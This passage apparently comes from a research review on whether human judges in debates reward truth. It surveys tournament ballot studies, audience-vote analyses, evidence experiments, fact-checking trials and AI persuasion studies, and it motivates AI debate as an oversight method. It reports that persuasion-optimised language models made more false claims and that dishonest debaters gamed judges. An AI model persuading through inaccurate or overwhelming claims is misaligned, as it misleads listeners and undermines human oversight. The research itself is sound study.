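| Analysis of the issues and refutation | 0.46 |
| Emotional and other motive appeals, humour, trustworthiness, ethical behaviour | 0.20 |
| How interesting the speaker was | 0.19 |
| Evidence | 0.14 |
| Grammar, articulation and word choice | 0.07 |
| Other aspects of delivery | 0.00 |

Because the method makes the groups uncorrelated, their squared correlations with team ratings can be added. All seven groups together account for about 53% of the variation in ratings, and organisation and analysis alone account for 43%. Delivery accounts for almost none, which suggests that experienced judges don't simply reward a pleasant voice.

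Steinfatt's ballots are less reassuring about whether judges reward truth. Giffin's judges had ranked evidence near the top, but in Steinfatt's analysis evidence accounts for only 2% of the variation when it forms its own group of ballot items. That figure depends on how the items are grouped. With five groups instead of seven, evidence fell into the same group as organisation and clarity, and that group correlated 0.47 with team ratings. A judge who already liked a team may also have rated its reasoning generously, so the correlations can't show what caused the decision.

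Judges' scores for trustworthiness and ethical behaviour, the ratings closest to honesty, correlated with their scores for humour and motive appeals, which work on listeners' desires or feelings. Perhaps judges found engaging speakers more trustworthy, or perhaps they had little evidence for rating any of these items. To check reliability, Steinfatt randomly divided each pair of ballots between two sets and analysed the sets separately. The patterns matched almost perfectly except for three items: trustworthiness, ethical behaviour and proper identification of sources. The judges, coaches with a median of ten years' experience, used a fairly stable standard for refutation but apparently not for honesty.

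### Do lay judges and experts pick the same winners?

In 2014, Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon compared expert and lay judges directly, and reported the results in that year's Monash Debating Review. They ran an invitational tournament for 16 of the world's best British Parliamentary teams, with about as many elite judges. They also recruited 40 university staff and high-performing students with no experience of competitive debating. After half an hour of orientation, these lay judges sat in panels of three alongside the expert panels in all 20 preliminary debates. Every judge wrote down a ranking of the four teams before discussing it with the panel.

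Barnes and McPartlon counted how many of the six possible pairs of the four teams two judges had put in opposite orders. Their averages imply that two experts on the same panel disagreed on about 33% of the pairs, and two lay judges on about 36%. Two random rankings would disagree on about half. The difference between experts and lay judges was not statistically significant. The three experts did not all start with the same ranking in any of the 20 debates.

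After discussion, the lay and expert panels reached identical or nearly identical rankings in 44% of cases and never came close to reversing each other's order. But the small differences added up, and two of the four finalists would have been different teams if lay panels had decided the tournament.

Earlier findings are consistent with Barnes and McPartlon's. Bartanen's *The case for using nontraditional judges in forensic contests*, which argues for using more lay judges, cites a 1991 study by Cox and Honse in which untrained judges' decisions did not differ substantially from those of trained judges. Two other studies found that even modest training made lay judges' decisions more like those of experienced judges.

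Some debaters would still object that judging needs training. The Monash Association of Debaters' *Not a judgement call* argues that being an ordinary voter is different from working out which team would best persuade an ordinary voter. A judge has to remember which team first made an argument and who answered it, and experienced judges develop shorthand for this. Keeping track matters most when the judge must decide between two teams on the same side. It should be less of a problem in AI debate, which has only two debaters and usually a written record.

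If two judges disagree about the winner of a debate with a correct answer, one of them must be wrong, so judges who disagreed in a third of such debates could average at most about 83% accuracy. But even high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two judges can believe the same false statistic.

Shared biases can also produce agreement between lay and expert judges. In Barnes and McPartlon's data, both tended to favour the opposition team that opens last and to mark down the team that opens the debate, and lay judges did so more strongly. The same pattern appeared in seven years of the tournament's results and at the 2014 world championship. Speaking order has nothing to do with who is right, so some of what lay and expert judges have in common is bias.

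Corbit (2017), in *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, describes how American college judges at first objected in their written decisions to very fast, jargon-filled speeches. They later accepted the style and coached their own students in it, and by the mid-1970s outsiders could no longer follow the debates. Corbit was arguing for a new way of judging, but the history suggests that agreement among experts can partly reflect what their community has grown used to.

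Barnes and McPartlon's lay judges were instructed to reject any claim that an ordinary educated person would reject, whether or not an opponent had refuted it. Tournament adjudicators usually can't do this. The lay judges could therefore have penalized an unchallenged falsehood that the experts had to let stand, but nobody has reported whether they did.

### The study nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have checked the claims in tournament speeches against the facts and compared the errors with the results. Whether the more truthful side tends to win tournament debates therefore remains untested. Such a study would take a lot of work but would not be especially difficult.

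Researchers would start with recorded debates and complete ballots. They would extract every checkable claim from each transcript, and at least two fact-checkers who didn't know the debate's result would mark each claim true, false or uncertain. They would also note how much the speaker's case depended on the claim and whether the other side challenged it. The American Forensic Association's *Code of Forensics Program and Forensics Tournament Standards for College and Universities* defines fabricated and distorted evidence. Researchers could use these definitions to separate speakers who misreport a source from those who accurately quote a mistaken one.

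A simple analysis would then estimate

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*(*E*₂ − *E*₁) + *c*(*S*₁ − *S*₂)

where *p* is the probability that side 1 wins, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two sides' numbers of false claims, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ measure their skill. The constant *a* allows for any advantage that comes from the side itself. If *b* is positive, judges tend to favour the side with fewer errors. With *b* = 0.1, for example, one extra error by the opponent would turn an even contest into a 52.5% chance of winning.

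The skill term is essential because better debaters may both make fewer mistakes and win for other reasons. One possible measure of skill is the Elo rating used in chess, which Kumar, Goekjian and Coates proposed for British Parliamentary debating in the same volume of the Monash Debating Review. On that scale, a team rated 200 points above another should beat it about 76% of the time. Researchers could also compare each team with itself across rounds, as Schwardmann and colleagues did with speakers.

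Researchers should analyse errors that the opposing team challenged separately from those it did not. If teams lose debates only because of challenged errors, the protection against false claims comes from the opponent. If they also lose because of unchallenged errors, judges are using their own knowledge, perhaps against the rules. Comparing lay panels with trained adjudicators would show whether training makes judges better at catching errors or only more likely to follow the rules.

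Skill could still distort the results in ways that a rating doesn't capture. For example, a losing team might take more risks with the facts. An experiment could avoid this problem by changing one figure in a recorded speech, such as 39,000 electric cars to 1 million, and randomly assigning panels to hear one version or the other. This would be less realistic, but it would show clearly whether the change affected the judges' decisions. Either design would test whether judges reward accurate statements, not whether they reach the correct verdict.

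The number of debates needed depends on how strong the effect is. If the side with fewer errors wins 60% of debates between equally skilled teams, researchers would need about 200 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If it wins 55%, they would need nearly 800. Policy debates would be especially slow to check. *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, written by a judge of the 1984 final of the National Debate Tournament, the American college championship, reports that the teams in that final introduced 192 quotations. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 32 hours.

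Some of the material already exists. Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots* gathers expert judges' ballots from 15 finals of the same championship between 2000 and 2015. Barnes and McPartlon's tournament is more promising for studying lay judges, because they filmed almost all of the 20 debates and recorded almost all of the judges' discussions. Twenty debates are far too few to estimate *b*, but researchers could listen to the discussions to learn whether anyone on either panel noticed a speaker's factual errors.

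## Audience votes in public debates

At many public debates, the audience picks the winner. Most audience members are lay judges, and they have no manual on which facts they may use. Researchers have compared audience votes with what the speakers said and how they said it. Audiences seem to reward focused argument and concrete examples, but also forceful delivery and speakers who share their politics. None of the researchers checked whether the winners' evidence was true.

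### Scoring by change of vote

Intelligence Squared is an American series of Oxford-style debates between experts. Listeners vote before and after each debate, with "undecided" as an option, and the side whose share of the vote grows more wins (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016, *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*).

Suppose 60 out of 100 listeners start in favour of a motion, 20 against and 20 undecided. Afterwards 65 are in favour, 32 against and 3 undecided. If the side that gains more votes wins, the opposing side wins by 12 to 5, although about twice as many listeners favour the motion as oppose it. If the motion is true, the wrong side has won even though more listeners are right than before. The judge in AI debate has to give a verdict, so the nearest equivalent is the second vote, not the change between votes.

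Organisers can also ask who debated better, but this measures something different. A listener can admire a speaker's case without changing their own opinion, or change their mind because of one good point in a poor speech.

An audience can report learning more from the side that loses its vote. In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, an AI system, argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world championships. Synced (2019) reported that support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%, which won him the debate. But almost 60% of the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge, and only 20% said so of Natarajan. The poll did not measure whether what they had learned was correct.

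Zhang and colleagues favour change of vote because it separates the effect of the debate from the audience's prior leaning, but the separation is incomplete. A side that starts with 80% support can gain at most 20 points, while its opponents have far more people to win over. A committed supporter can also claim to be undecided at first and then "convert". Both problems matter more when results are close, and in 30% of the 108 debates that Zhang and colleagues studied, the two sides' gains differed by less than 10 percentage points.

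### Listeners who already agree

Members of the website Debate.org debated in writing and voted on each other's debates. Voters gave their opinion on the topic before and after reading, and separately said which debater had the more convincing arguments, the more reliable sources, the better conduct, and the better spelling and grammar. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) used these votes to compare the influence of a debater's language with that of the voter's existing beliefs.

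One test used political debates between a conservative and a liberal. The task was to predict which debater each conservative or liberal voter would give more points. Always guessing the more common result was right 50.9% of the time. Predictions based on features of the debaters' language were right 59.6% of the time, and predictions based only on which debater shared the voter's ideology were right 80.4% of the time. Adding language to ideology helped very little.

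The comparison puts language at a slight disadvantage, because a program that sees only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate and so could never have been right more than 75.4% of the time. But that limit is low because people who read the same debate often chose different winners.

Prior belief mattered less when Durmus and Cardie looked at changes of opinion. In religious debates between an atheist and a Christian, they considered only voters who had changed their stance, and predicted which debater had convinced them. Predictions based on shared religious belief were right 65.4% of the time, against 56.1% for the simplest guess, and predictions based on the debaters' language were equally accurate. The two tests used different topics and beliefs, so they are only loosely comparable. Some of these voters may also have been undecided at first and then sided with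 the debater who shared their beliefs.

An audience's political makeup can therefore decide who it says "debated better". Suppose 70 of 100 voters are liberals, 30 are conservatives, and 80% of each group prefer the debater who shares their politics. The liberal debater gets 56 votes from liberals and 6 from conservatives, and wins by 62 to 38. With 70 conservatives and 30 liberals, the conservative debater would win the same debate by the same margin, even though the facts were the same.

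Debate.org's voters chose to join the site and picked which debates to vote on, and they could see the debaters' profiles. In *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (2019), Durmus and Cardie predicted the overall winners of 1,635 longer debates. Their predictions were 68.4% accurate when based on facts about the people involved, such as the debaters' records and their similarity to the voters, and 60.3% accurate when based on language. Past success was one of the best predictors, so some of the predictive power of these personal facts must reflect the debaters' skill and not only the voters' prejudice.

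Scoring by change of vote removes much of the head start a friendly audience gives one side, but it doesn't make the audience representative. People who choose to attend may be unusually stubborn or unusually open to persuasion.

### The Danish televised debates

A random sample of the public avoids most of this problem. Between 1975 and 1985, the Danish Broadcasting Corporation televised 37 one-hour debates on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 18. The studio audience was a hundred "jurors" drawn at random from Silkeborg, a town whose party support mirrored the country's. In *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* (1998), Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech studied what the successful debaters had in common.

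The two debaters in each programme argued for their own views. Each questioned three witnesses, whom the opponent then cross-examined. Jurors voted secretly by push button after short opening statements and again at the end, so the results don't include any votes gained during the openings. The researchers counted the debater with the larger net gain as the winner. Debaters who began in the minority won exactly as often as those who began ahead, so a head start doesn't seem to have distorted this measure much.

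Recordings of 31 debates survived. For each feature of a performance, Kock and colleagues looked at debates in which one side had it and the other did not. These are some of the clearest results:

| Feature | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the questioning of witnesses on a point of their own | 19 | 2 |
| Used firm gestures to stress key points | 13 | 2 |
| Explicitly limited their claim in the closing speech | 12 | 3 |
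| Fixed an intense gaze on witnesses or audience | 11 | 0 |
| Rested the closing speech on one main reason | 11 | 3 |
| Gave several independent reasons in the closing speech | 2 | 12 |
| Spoke in a monotonous voice | 1 | 10 |
| Relied on abstract principles | 0 | 8 |

For instance, an opponent of abortion limited his claim by saying that the issue was whether abortions may be performed for any reason, not whether they may occur at all. "No one should have the right to exterminate others" is an appeal to abstract principle. Kock and colleagues suspect that such appeals fail because they give listeners no new information about the issue.

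They concluded from the overall pattern that the jurors "cast their vote for evidence and thoughtful reasoning". The typical winner pressed one point, supported it in detail and claimed no more than necessary. Debaters who accused their opponent of a hidden agenda won twice and lost seven times.

The researchers also used arithmetic to argue that debaters benefit from persuading people who disagree with them. On average, about 10 jurors were undecided at the first vote and 90 had taken a side. About eight of the undecided later chose a side, and about nine of the others switched. An undecided juror who picks a side changes the margin by one vote, but a juror who switches changes it by two, so switchers accounted for up to 18 votes of margin and undecided jurors for up to eight. The researchers also formed an impression, which they did not test statistically, from the 20 debates for which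 they knew how jurors had moved. The debaters who were best at persuading opponents seemed moderate, polite and concrete, while those who mainly attracted undecided jurors seemed to lean towards ideological and categorical arguments.

The evidence for fairness is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Debaters who were more hostile than their opponents won four times and lost four times. Calling witnesses who are neutral or agree with the other side is very fair, but four of the five debaters who did so lost. Several of the most lopsided win-loss records are for gaze, gesture and voice. Kock and colleagues interpret these as signs of energy and commitment, but a debater can have both and still be wrong.

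The study was also exploratory. The researchers had no hypothesis to test, examined more than 30 features, and warned readers not to take their significance tests literally. For example, debaters with university degrees won ten times and lost twice. A feature unrelated to winning would produce a record at least that good about 2% of the time, so anyone who tests 50 such features should expect to find one. Chance is a poor explanation for a record of 19 to 2, but the researchers coded the features themselves and knew who had won, which could have influenced their judgment of who got the last word.

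The researchers' judgments about quality raise the same concern. Twenty-two debaters devoted a whole witness to a first-hand account of a specific case, and they did only slightly better than average. After the researchers excluded five whose cases they judged irrelevant or trivial, debaters with such accounts had nine wins and two losses.

Even if the associations are real, their cause is uncertain. Ending on a strong point may win votes, or a debater with the better case may find it easier to end on one. Under the second explanation, the true side would have an advantage if the better case were usually the true one, but the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

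### Strong topics and style

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate the substance of a case from its style. They used 118 Intelligence Squared debates, including nearly all of those Zhang and colleagues had studied. They reasoned that some topics help one side however it presents them. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the topic of innocent people being executed helps the abolitionists.

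A program divided each debate into topics, about 14 on average, by looking for words that occur together. It then gave each topic a hidden label, strong or weak, for each side, so a topic could be strong for both. The program also counted features of style, such as questions, pronouns and emotional words, separately for strong and weak topics.

Let *F*(*h*) and *A*(*h*) be the lists of counts for the sides for and against the motion, given a set of labels *h*, and let *w* be a list of weights that says how much each count matters. The program calculates two scores:

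*S*_for = max over *h* of *w* · [*F*(*h*) − *A*(*h*)]

*S*_against = max over *h* of *w* · [*A*(*h*) − *F*(*h*)]

It finds the labels that make each side look best, and predicts a win for the side with the higher score.

The program infers which topics are strong without being given labels. The version that did best first labels each topic as strong for whichever side uses it more. It then finds weights that fit the known winners, uses those weights to choose better labels, and repeats until the weights settle. "Strong" therefore means roughly "discussed in the way that winning sides discuss their topics".

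Wang and colleagues tested the program on each of the 118 debates after training it on the other 117. It was right in 87 of them (73.7%). A program that used the same style features without the strength labels was right in 78, and always guessing the side in favour would have been right in 60. With so few debates, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 81%. The 73.7% is also the best result from several versions of the program, the worst of which scored 67.8%.

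The 74% figure measures how often the program correctly predicted the audience's vote, not how often the audience was right. If listeners always fell for the same trick, a program could learn the trick and predict their votes perfectly.

Wang and colleagues also found that 59.5% of winners' topics were strong, compared with 54.5% of losers'. That result is partly circular, since they trained the program on the outcomes of the same debates. More convincing evidence comes from three annotators who rated the topics in 20 debates without knowing the results. Among topics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4% of the winners' and 30.1% of the losers' as strong. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

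So audiences and independent readers seem to respond to some of the same content, but content can be persuasive without being sound. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that the gory details of a murder might be a strong topic for supporters of the death penalty. Such details could move an audience whether or not executions deter anyone.

Zhang and colleagues found that winners took up more of the points their opponents had raised during the discussion, mostly to challenge them. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, which depends on an opponent who attacks false claims. But speakers can also challenge true claims, and they counted both kinds of challenge alike in their analysis.

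### A language model against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates. Five independent raters judged each anonymised debate, picking a winner and scoring the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

The model won 51.2% of the time, which matches 256 wins out of 500 individual verdicts and is too close to half to show that either the model or the humans were better. The model ranked sixth among the 21 debaters by average score. It generally did better than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about as well on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

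These averages don't show which qualities led raters to choose a winner. If presentation counted for a lot, a debater with equal substance and better presentation should have won clearly more than half the time. The near-even result is some evidence that presentation counted for little, but other differences between the model and the humans could have cancelled out its effect.

In this experiment, raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. Better arguments may have caused both the verdict and the change of opinion, or raters may have adjusted their opinions to fit the verdict they had just given.

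The model, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024, so its win rate is a poor guide to current systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI can now out-persuade human experts (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026).

### Emotion and apparent evidence

The findings on emotion are indirect and mixed. In Denmark, teams that drew more laughter than their opponents won six times and lost 14, but at Intelligence Squared, winning teams drew more laughter during the discussion. Kock and colleagues wondered whether jokes make a speaker on a serious issue look insincere, and whether Danish audiences are unusual. Amusing an audience is also only one way of arousing feeling.

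Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring emotional appeal by counting emotional words. In their model, strong topics were associated with sad, disgusted and generally negative language, and weak topics with joyful or intensely emotional language. Sad subjects may make good arguments, so these associations don't show that a speaker would gain votes by sounding sadder.

Using more evidence did not reliably win votes. Danish teams that used clearly more statistics than their opponents won four times and lost seven. Wang and colleagues' program associated frequent numbers with weak topics. But Danish debaters who called professional researchers as witnesses won nine times and lost twice, while those who called ordinary people won three times and lost eight. Jurors may have trusted expertise more than figures, or the debaters who found good experts may have been better prepared.

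These studies all concern how evidence looked to an audience. Debate.org gave two points for the more reliable sources and three for the more convincing arguments, but voters decided which sources were reliable. Shared politics predicted much of their scoring, so it may have influenced that decision too. Belluzzo and colleagues' raters scored evidence as part of a performance. Kock and colleagues thought the Danish format rewarded "accurate discourse", but they did not test accuracy, and their definition of a specific instance allowed hypothetical cases as well as real ones.

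Some experiments add fact-checks to debates, but Wang and colleagues' program could not detect false figures. In the death penalty debate, a speaker said that 4.1% of people convicted of capital crimes were innocent. If the speaker had said 41%, the program would have counted the same amount of numerical evidence.

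## Experiments that vary facts, evidence and emotion

Audience votes can't show whether good evidence wins debates or merely tends to come from speakers who win for other reasons, such as better preparation. Experimenters can test this by giving similar groups of listeners versions of a message that differ in only one respect. Communication researchers have done this with evidence and emotion since the 1950s, and two large recent studies also checked whether the persuasive claims were true. Claims that look factual seem to persuade ordinary listeners, but listeners seem much less able to favour accurate ones. However, almost none of the speakers in these experiments had an opponent.

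### Can listeners tell good evidence from bad?

Early experimenters tested whether evidence makes a speech more persuasive. They gave some listeners a speech made of bare assertions and others a similar speech with facts or testimony added. James McCroskey reviewed nine such experiments in *A summary of experimental research on the effects of evidence* (1969). In two of them, evidence increased the speech's effect on opinions, while two more showed a trend in that direction and five showed no significant effect.

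Those results look worse for evidence than they are. Statistical significance depends partly on sample size, as *Argumentation explicitness and persuasive effect* (1998) notes, so small experiments can miss real effects. Nadler (1982), in *Evidence Usage in Persuasion*, points out that the "no evidence" version could contain the same information without its source, in which case the experiment only tested whether naming a source helps. Naming a source does seem to help. *Persuasion*, a handbook chapter on this research, reports a pooled analysis by O'Keefe in which messages that identified their sources were more persuasive and more credible. According to a 1988 review by Reinard, which the chapter also cites, a vague phrase such as "a study found" doesn't work, and neither does naming a person without indicating who they are.

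Few experimenters varied the quality of the evidence. Smith reviews the early attempts in *The Effects of Truth and Desirability Evidence* (1972). Dresser in 1963 and Gardner in 1966 compared messages containing evidence that a panel had rated high in quality with messages containing low-quality evidence, and neither found a significant difference in how far opinions moved. Harte concluded in 1971 that "audiences are not notably successful at applying the appropriate tests of evidence". Warren, however, found that testimony was more persuasive when he attributed it to a highly credible authority. A good source is more likely to be right, but Warren changed only the name attached to the testimony, so a debater who invented a good source would get the same benefit.

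People do notice some faults in arguments. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes recent experiments in which participants rated arguments about political claims. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, giving lower ratings to arguments whose evidence partly contradicted the conclusion and lower ratings still to appeals to authority. Readers can spot both faults from the text alone, which they can't do with a false statistic.

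The handbook chapter offers two explanations for why explicit evidence persuades. Listeners who care about the issue may examine the evidence closely, and then good evidence helps the speaker's case while bad evidence backfires. Less involved listeners may take the presence of evidence alone as a sign of a strong case, so even bad evidence persuades them. Judges in AI debate would presumably pay attention, but that only helps with faults they can detect.

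### Facts and feelings

Experiments on emotion don't show that it persuades people more than facts do. In a pooled analysis that the handbook chapter cites, Allen and Preiss found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories about individual cases. Allen, Fucilla and McKellips then tested 15 messages on 1,270 participants and found that a story combined with statistics was more persuasive than either alone. In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, an experiment that also varied vividness, statistics were again more persuasive than stories, and vivid statistics still had an effect a week later. However, comparing stories with statistics is only a rough test of emotional appeals, because some stories are unemotional and some statistics are frightening.

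Research on particular emotions is more mixed. Messages that frighten people more also tend to change their attitudes more. Blunter guilt appeals arouse more guilt but persuade less, probably because they also make people angry. People who are already in a good mood are easier to persuade and examine arguments less carefully, but this effect disappears when something prompts them to think about why they feel good. A debater might be able to protect a judge by pointing out an opponent's emotional appeal, although the moods in those experiments had nothing to do with the message.

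Feelings can also affect what people think is true. Smith cites experiments from the 1960s in which people's judgments of a proposition's truth depended partly on how desirable they found it. Unlike most of the others, Smith's own experiment included an opposing message. Each of 273 students read one message for a proposition and one against it. Each message contained evidence that its conclusion was true, evidence that its conclusion was desirable, or no evidence, which gave nine possible pairings. The students' ratings of truth and desirability largely followed the order Smith had predicted.

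Several weeks later, after lessons on using evidence in arguments, 166 students read the messages, and the predicted order no longer appeared. Most had also taken part the first time, so the lessons may not explain the change. Training judges to assess evidence may still be worthwhile, but this experiment gives no sign that a few weeks of it will help.

None of these researchers tested whether emotional appeals help the wrong side more than the right one, which is what matters most for judge accuracy.

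### Fact-checking a debate while people watch

Wintersieck (2017), in *Debating the Truth*, tested what happens when a third party tells the audience which claims are true. The 321 participants watched an edited debate between Chris Christie and Barbara Buono, the candidates for governor of New Jersey in 2013. In nine versions, a fact-check in a banner at the bottom of the screen rated a candidate's statements as accurate, inaccurate or a mixture. The banner named Fox, MSNBC or the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact as its source.

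When a fact-check banner confirmed what a candidate said, viewers rated that candidate's performance higher and were more likely to say the candidate had won. When the banner said the candidate was wrong, both measures fell. A "half true" rating had no more effect than showing no fact-check.

Wintersieck (2017) reports in *Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate* that voting intentions also changed, even among some partisans. Strong Republicans were 16% more likely to say they would vote for Buono, the Democrat, after seeing a banner that confirmed her honesty, and independents were 54% more likely. These percentages are imprecise because each version had about 30 viewers.

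The result is encouraging for AI debate because it suggests that lay judges care about accuracy once they know who is accurate. But the viewers were responding to a label, and its source, PolitiFact or a partisan channel, made no detectable difference. Wintersieck worries that false fact-checks from parties and campaigns could mislead voters in the same way. In AI debate, the opponent does the fact-checking and is trying to win, so a false accusation might hurt an honest debater as much as a true one would hurt a dishonest debater.

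*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* reports a less hopeful result from an experiment with 2,480 French voters during the 2017 presidential campaign. Misleading statements by Marine Le Pen about the refugee crisis were highly persuasive. Voters who also saw the official figures learned the facts, but this didn't change their conclusions about policy or their support for Le Pen. The results may differ partly because Wintersieck's viewers were judging a performance as well as choosing a candidate. A debate judge could similarly accept a factual correction and still be persuaded by the argument.

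### More claims, less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by how much more participants agreed with the model's position afterwards than a control group did.

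The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as presenting plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"). The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. The facts-and-evidence strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Other persuaders might use those techniques more skilfully, so the results only show how well each strategy worked when these models used it.

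Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and score each one's accuracy using web searches. In a sample of messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

They also tended to make the models less accurate. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models were much less accurate when they followed the information strategy. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. Rounding to 10 and 25 claims, listeners would have heard about 16 true claims instead of 8, and about 9 false ones instead of 2.

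Selecting for persuasiveness had a similar effect. In one procedure, an AI system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second system, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Developers of AI debate would also reward whatever convinces a judge, though their systems would face an opponent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Those conversations also contained four times as many claims, so each listener heard nearly seven false claims instead of about one.

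The false claims seem to have been a by-product of this persuasiveness, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information strategy. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims gave no significant extra benefit once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

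### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether their partner was human. In the first three, persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions.

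The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the positions by vote, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive than every group:

| Persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
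|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but this improvement could be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

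The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It was then exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well understood they felt.

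Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won mainly by supplying more information. Across the 13 groups and models they compared, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters made about 4.6. The researchers varied length and speed, not the number of claims directly, so longer messages may have persuaded listeners by giving them less chance to think of objections.

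Emotional skill doesn't seem to have helped the human persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but this isn't a controlled comparison because the persuaders chose their own approach. In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers asked listeners to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, yet listeners also rated it higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion.

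Listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that was inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An automated system checked the facts, and its mistakes would make any real relationship look weaker, but a strong relationship is unlikely when the measured correlation is this close to zero.

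### Looking factual and being true

These findings make it important to distinguish between rewarding information and rewarding truth. Suppose a speaker makes *T* true claims and *F* false ones, and listeners' opinions shift by

shift = *a* + *b*·*T* + *c*·*F*

where *a* is the effect of everything else in the message. Listeners reward claims that look factual if *b* and *c* are both positive. They reward accuracy only if *b* is larger than *c*. The 2025 experiments gave no sign that *c* is larger than *b*, so lying brought no special advantage. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, which suggests that telling the truth brought no special advantage either.

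If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, which was the slope in the 2025 experiments, a speaker who makes 12 true claims gains 3.6 points, while one who makes 12 true claims and 8 false ones gains 6. The real relationship is probably not linear, but the example shows how a listener who responds to evidence can still favour the less accurate speaker.

An opponent could change this by exposing a false claim. *c* may then fall below zero, as it seems to have done for candidates whom Wintersieck's banners contradicted. The handbook chapter also reports that speakers persuade best when they raise the other side's arguments and refute them, so listeners respond to rebuttal. But McCroskey found that when a message included evidence, an opposing message immediately afterwards persuaded listeners less. Listeners may therefore still believe a false claim with a convincing source after hearing a correct reply.

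Making many claims also gives a debater an advantage, because an opponent can't examine 37 claims properly in a reply of ordinary length. AI debate can reduce this advantage by giving both sides the same strict word limit, but that doesn't make judges favour the accurate side.

As with tournament motions, nobody knew which side was right about the policies, so the recent experiments can't show whether listeners ended up with the right opinion.

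## Human debaters arguing questions with known answers

When experimenters know the right answer to a question, they can check whether the judge reaches it. Such experiments with human debaters have given conflicting results. In the most encouraging one, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates about short stories, compared with 74% of consultancies. Two earlier experiments on similar stories found no benefit from showing judges arguments for both answers. At OpenAI, dishonest debaters found so many ways to win debates about physics that the researchers repeatedly changed the rules, but they never found a rule that stopped one particular tactic.

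### Debates about stories the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long and kept only hard questions. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone who had unlimited time got them right. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that careful readers most often named as the best decoy.

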